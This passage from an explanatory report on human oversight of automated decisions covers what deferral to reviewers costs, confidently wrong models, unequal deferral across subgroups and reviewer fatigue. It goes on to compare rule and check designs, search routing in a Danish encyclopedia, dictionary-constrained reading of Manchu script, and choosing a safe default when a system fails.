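| Total errors | 5,250 | 3,600 |

The second design costs $750,000 more and avoids 1,650 errors, which is about $455 per error avoided. The designs differ only in how they treat 150,000 cases. The fast system gets 3,150 of these wrong (2.1%), and reviewers would get 1,500 wrong (1%). Chow's rule gives the same figure, because each $5 review lowers the chance of an error by 1.1 percentage points, and $5/0.011 is about $455.

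At 80% coverage, reviewers make more than half of the errors. Sending them the other 800,000 cases as well would raise the cost to about $5 million. It would also raise the number of errors to 10,000, because the fast system is more accurate than a person on those cases.

Whether $455 is a good price depends on what an error costs and who bears it. Suppose an error does $2,000 of harm to a customer, but only one customer in five complains and each complaint costs the organisation $100. The extra reviews would prevent $3.3 million of harm, but an error costs the organisation only $20 on average, so it would choose 95% coverage. The incentive was even worse in Robodebt, because the department counted false debts as savings. By its figures, an error had a negative cost, so a review that removed one could not have paid for itself.

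A designer who doesn't want to put a price on errors can set a required reliability for the whole process and then look for an affordable way to reach it. *READY or Not* (2026) takes this approach with AI agents in companies, judging each possible setting by its reliability, human oversight and cost together.

### Errors that confidence does not reveal

Suppose the million cases include 1,000 of a rare kind, and the fast system decides all of them wrongly with high confidence. Reducing coverage from 95% to 80% costs an extra $750,000 and cuts the system's errors from 4,750 to 1,600, but it corrects none of the errors on these rare cases.

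Such errors are most likely on unfamiliar cases. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models that classify satellite and aerial images under increasingly thick simulated cloud. Under the thickest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models remained confident enough to classify almost every image. On clear images, deferring the 10% of images on which the models were least confident improved accuracy, but this gain shrank to nothing as the cloud thickened. Calibrating the models on clear images did not help under heavy cloud. Another method roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clear images.

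A model's confidence may also fail to drop when it has less evidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) found that cutting the frames Google's Gemini received from each video by two-thirds changed its confidence only modestly.

One remedy is to use a signal other than the model's confidence. Lehmann and colleagues suggest measuring how far an image is from the training data, but they have not shown that this improves decisions. A plain rule would be enough for some known problems. If a separate program can estimate cloud cover, the system can defer every image that is more than half covered, however confident the classifier is. Handschuh and colleagues advise designers never to use a model's confidence to decide which cases to defer. That seems too strict for familiar cases, given the results for clinical trials and agents, but it is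 sensible when a system is likely to receive new kinds of case.

### Who benefits from deferral

Deferral can raise average accuracy while doing little for the subgroup that needs it most. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst-served subgroup, but from 77% to 95% on the next-worst. On photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy on the worst-served subgroup fell as the model deferred more, because within that subgroup the model was most confident when it was wrong.

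In chest X-ray data from Jones and colleagues, a model looking for fluid around the lung can learn to detect the drain used to treat it instead, as the collapsed-lung detector did. The model can then label an untreated patient healthy with high confidence, and so fail to defer the patients who most need a second look. When the researchers used a training method that evened out accuracy across subgroups, deferral helped every subgroup, but the method requires someone to label the subgroups first.

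Newer image models can also decline to answer more often for some subgroups than for others. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models on pictures of land and water birds, some shown against the wrong background. They aimed for 80% coverage and measured confidence by the gap between a model's top two scores. Coverage for the least-answered subgroup was 13–22 points below average. Using the top score alone reduced this difference to 4–6 points but raised the overall error rate by about two points. On a second collection, of everyday objects in six settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5–7 points. A designer therefore can't assume that a confidence measure found fairer on one task will be fairer on another.

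Deferral is sometimes spread more evenly across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether pupils will answer a question correctly. When 20% of all predictions were deferred, the rate was 19–22% for each gender group, but ranged from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) nevertheless calls deferral to people "far from a neutral fix", because models tend to be less certain about groups with little training data.

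*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a method that avoids penalising small groups for their size. When a subgroup has little data, the method relies on the larger groups that contain it, and it declines to predict only when the evidence rules out every possible answer.

A high deferral rate is not necessarily bad for a subgroup, because its members may get more careful decisions, though they wait longer for them. When the model is confidently wrong about a subgroup, its members get quick decisions with no review.

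### The limits of human review

The worked example used a fixed reviewer error rate of 1%, but reviewers receive four times as many cases at 80% coverage as at 95%. If tiredness raised their error rate to 1.5% at 80% coverage, total errors would be 4,600, and each avoided error would cost about $1,150 instead of $455. If the rate rose to just over 1.8%, the extra $750,000 would not reduce total errors.

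Reviewers may also get into the habit of approving the fast system's answers without checking them. The system is right on about 98% of the additional 150,000 cases, so a reviewer who does this will seldom be wrong, but those cases will contain as many errors as if nobody had reviewed them. This habit is hard to rule out at SF Express, where auditors saw the program's recommendation first. An organisation can measure how often reviewers miss an error by mixing in cases with known answers.

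The number of reviewers also limits how many cases a system can defer. Handschuh and colleagues warn that sending every disagreement between a rule and a model to a person would overwhelm a payment desk. If cases arrive faster than reviewers can clear them, the queue grows and deferred cases wait longer. The $5 cost of deferral doesn't include the harm caused by that delay, such as harm to a patient whose X-ray waits a month.

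### Comparing the designs

A confidence threshold is one way to decide which cases get special treatment, and the table below lists others. The pattern catalogue by Handschuh and colleagues covers all of these alternatives except the list of stored corrections, which is the safety net from aircraft collision avoidance.

| Design | Guarantee | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion rules at the start | No case that meets a listed condition reaches the model | Every excluded case needs a fallback | Kinds of case nobody listed, and wrong input data |
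| Chain from cheap to expensive methods | None on accuracy, but most cases stay cheap | Hard cases pay for every step | Wrong answers that the cheap step accepts |
| Stored corrections for known failures | The right answer on every stored case | Finding and storing the failures | Failures that nobody has found |
| Rules that veto a model's output | No action that the rules forbid | Refused proposals and repeated attempts | Bad actions that the rules allow |
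| All checks must agree | A new check can never loosen the result | False alarms from every check | Cases that every check gets wrong |

Exclusion rules, such as the age limit for X-ray software, need few resources. A veto comes later, after the model has proposed something, so it suits systems that act, such as an agent that sends refunds. The rules may also give the model a reason for the refusal so that it can try again. Handschuh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model alone produced workable plans about 12% of the time. When a reliable checker reported the errors in its plans back to it, the success rate in one kind of task rose to 82%. They also cite evidence that models asked to correct their own work without such a check became less accurate.

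Requiring every check to agree before releasing a payment did well in the test on synthetic invoices, but each added check increases the share of legitimate payments wrongly held. If each check wrongly holds 2% of legitimate payments and errors are independent, three checks together hold about 6% and ten hold about 18%. Handschuh and colleagues recommend this design only where a wrong hold costs much less than a wrong release and where the checks examine different evidence.

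They also warn that what they call a "decorative check" can undo any of these designs. The program runs the check and records the result, but no later step uses it. An auditor reading the log would see a failed check beside a payment that went through anyway.

Sometimes the best design is a language model without rules. On a simple review of five documents, the model alone was right in all 12 runs. It cost 0.28 cents a run, compared with 0.72 cents for the hybrid, and took a third of the time. In the interview test described earlier, the hybrid became worthwhile at about 64 questions, where the two cost about the same. The model alone made 50 errors in interviews of 64 and 96 questions, and 45 of them were in the unsafe direction.

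### Routing searches in an encyclopedia

A designer who wants to reserve an expensive method for hard cases has to be able to identify them. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied this problem in the Danish National Encyclopedia, where a language model answers questions using passages from about 240,000 articles. If the search finds no passages, the system declines to answer.

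The good search method that needs the least computation combines keywords with similarity of meaning. The method that needs the most has a language model write an imaginary answer, then looks for passages that resemble it. Results on test queries written by a language model suggested that over 90% of queries needed a language model's help with the search. Of 1,000 real queries, only 27.8% needed that help, because the combined keyword and meaning search found something for the rest. Real users mostly type a few keywords, such as "human anatomy", which often match an article directly, while the artificial queries were longer and used more varied words.

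Hussain and Nielbo first tried to predict from the query alone which search would work best. Their best classifier achieved 2.4% of the possible improvement over always using the most resource-intensive search. On 5,000 new queries from real users, it sent over 90% to that search. More complex models mostly did worse. Whether a query is hard depends on what the encyclopedia contains, which the system can check only by searching.

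The designers then built a chain that starts with the search that uses fewer resources and moves to a more demanding one only if the first finds nothing. An automatic judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, giving a 1 when there was no answer.

| | Always the most expensive search | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.944 | 4.084 |
| Average time | 96.2 seconds | 65.6 seconds |
| Queries that need a language model to search | 100% | 27.8% |

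The chain performed better and was 31.8% faster on average, but it was slower for the hardest 15.5% of queries, which went through every step and took about 161 seconds. Skipping unnecessary work after a failed search would cut that to about 125 seconds, which is still slower than going straight to the most resource-intensive method.

The chain also stops as soon as it finds any passage, even one that doesn't answer the question. Of the 722 queries that stopped at the first step, the more resource-intensive search would have given a better answer for 19.3% (about 139), but the system records these as answered and never tries it. However, that search would have done worse on 21.2%, and by a larger margin. Moving past the first step whenever it found fewer than two or three passages lowered the average score. To improve the answers to those 139 queries, the chain would need to test whether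 a passage answers the question, which is much harder than testing whether it found one.

### Words outside the dictionary

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Governs Accuracy*, trained a model to read images of single words in Manchu, a language of China's Qing dynasty. The model often gets one letter wrong. Restricting its answers to a dictionary of 29,024 words corrects many of these mistakes but guarantees that it misreads any word not in the dictionary. Many words are missing because Manchu forms them by adding chains of suffixes to a root.

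The paper calls the share of words that appear in the dictionary its coverage, which is closer to what this report calls scope. With a strict dictionary, overall accuracy equals that share multiplied by accuracy on the words the dictionary contains. Yu and colleagues tried to raise that share by generating about 510,000 candidate words from known roots and suffixes. They also tried a fallback in which the program reads each image once with the dictionary and once without, and uses the reading without it if the dictionary's best word fits the image much worse.

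| Method | Accuracy per image | Accuracy per word |
|---|---|---|
| No dictionary | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| Dictionary | 82.4% | 56.2% |
| Dictionary and 250,000 generated words | 84.2% | 66.5% |
| Dictionary and all generated words | 81.5% | 66.5% |
| Dictionary and 250,000 generated words, with fallback | 82.6% | 75.6% |
| Dictionary with fallback | 85.5% | 76.1% |

The last column counts every word equally, however many images of it the test contains, so rare words have much more influence. The strict dictionary improves accuracy per image by 2.6 points but cuts accuracy per word by almost 18. A developer who looked only at accuracy per image would adopt a rule that lowers accuracy on many of the less common words.

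The generated words add correct answers but also plausible wrong ones, so the model makes more errors with the larger dictionary on words the original already contained. The small dictionary with a fallback was best on both measures.

The fallback depends on detecting that a word is missing from the dictionary. In one version of the model, the program caught 76.1% of the images of missing words and wrongly overrode the dictionary on 3.4% of the other images. It silently replaced the remaining 23.9% of missing words with genuine Manchu words that a reader might not question. Perfect detection would raise that version's accuracy per image from 86.0% to 88.3%. With the larger dictionary, the program caught fewer missing words and made more than twice as many mistakes on the rest.

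### What rules cost to keep

Rules cost almost nothing to run, but someone has to write them and keep them correct. Suppose a rule for one rare kind of case costs $2,000 a year to maintain, including checks that it does not interfere with other rules, and sending a case to a reviewer costs $5. The rule then saves money only if there are more than 400 such cases a year. With fewer, it is cheaper to write a simple condition that recognises the case and let a person decide it. Many of the rarest kinds of case will fall below 400 a year.

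Interference between rules takes more work to manage as a system grows, as it did with XCON, but software can do some of the checking. Handschuh and colleagues planted one fault in each of a series of rule sets, programs and prompts of different sizes. Automatic checks found every structural fault in the rule sets, whatever their size. As the programs and prompts grew, a language model reviewing them began to overlook missing rules and rules that could never apply.

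A structural check can't detect a rule that is consistent but contradicts the policy behind it. To catch such rules, Handschuh and colleagues had a language model compare the decisions that a rule change would alter with the stated reason for the change. The model found the planted contradiction in 29 of 30 reviews and raised no objection in 29 of 30 reviews of sound changes. The changes were short and the contradictions plain, so the model would probably make more mistakes on harder cases. In this design the model only raises objections, and a person decides what to do about them.

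### Choosing a default

Every design also needs a default for cases where no rule applies, a check fails or nobody answers. The usual default is to hold the case, which works well at a payment desk because a clerk will look at the transfer the next day. Handschuh and colleagues make review of held cases a condition of the design, because holding a case that nobody reviews has the same effect as refusing it.

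Even a payment desk may not want to hold every transfer when its language model stops working. Handschuh and colleagues describe an alternative in which the rules decide alone until the model is back. Suppose the desk handles 10,000 transfers a day, including 10 frauds that average $5,000, and the rules alone catch seven. In a one-day outage, the desk would lose about $15,000 by relying on the rules, or spend $50,000 to have clerks check every transfer at $5 each. If the frauds averaged $20,000, checking every transfer would be cheaper. The calculation also changes if criminals can learn about an outage or cause one, because they will send more fraudulent transfers while the model is down.

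In other systems, stopping or refusing can be the dangerous choice. Handschuh and colleagues give the example of a withheld emergency call. If sending an ambulance needlessly costs $1,000 and failing to send one to a real emergency loses a life, valued at $10 million, the service should send one whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 1 in 10,000. A filter that rejected unclear calls would therefore have the wrong default. Similarly, a car that stops whenever its system is uncertain is safe in a car park but not in the fast lane of a freeway, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

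The right default can therefore differ even when the failure is the same. A payment desk that gets no answer about a suspicious transfer can hold the money for a day. But if a benefits office gets no answer about someone's earnings, withholding the money may leave that person unable to buy food, so the office might do better to keep paying the last confirmed amount while an officer asks the employer.
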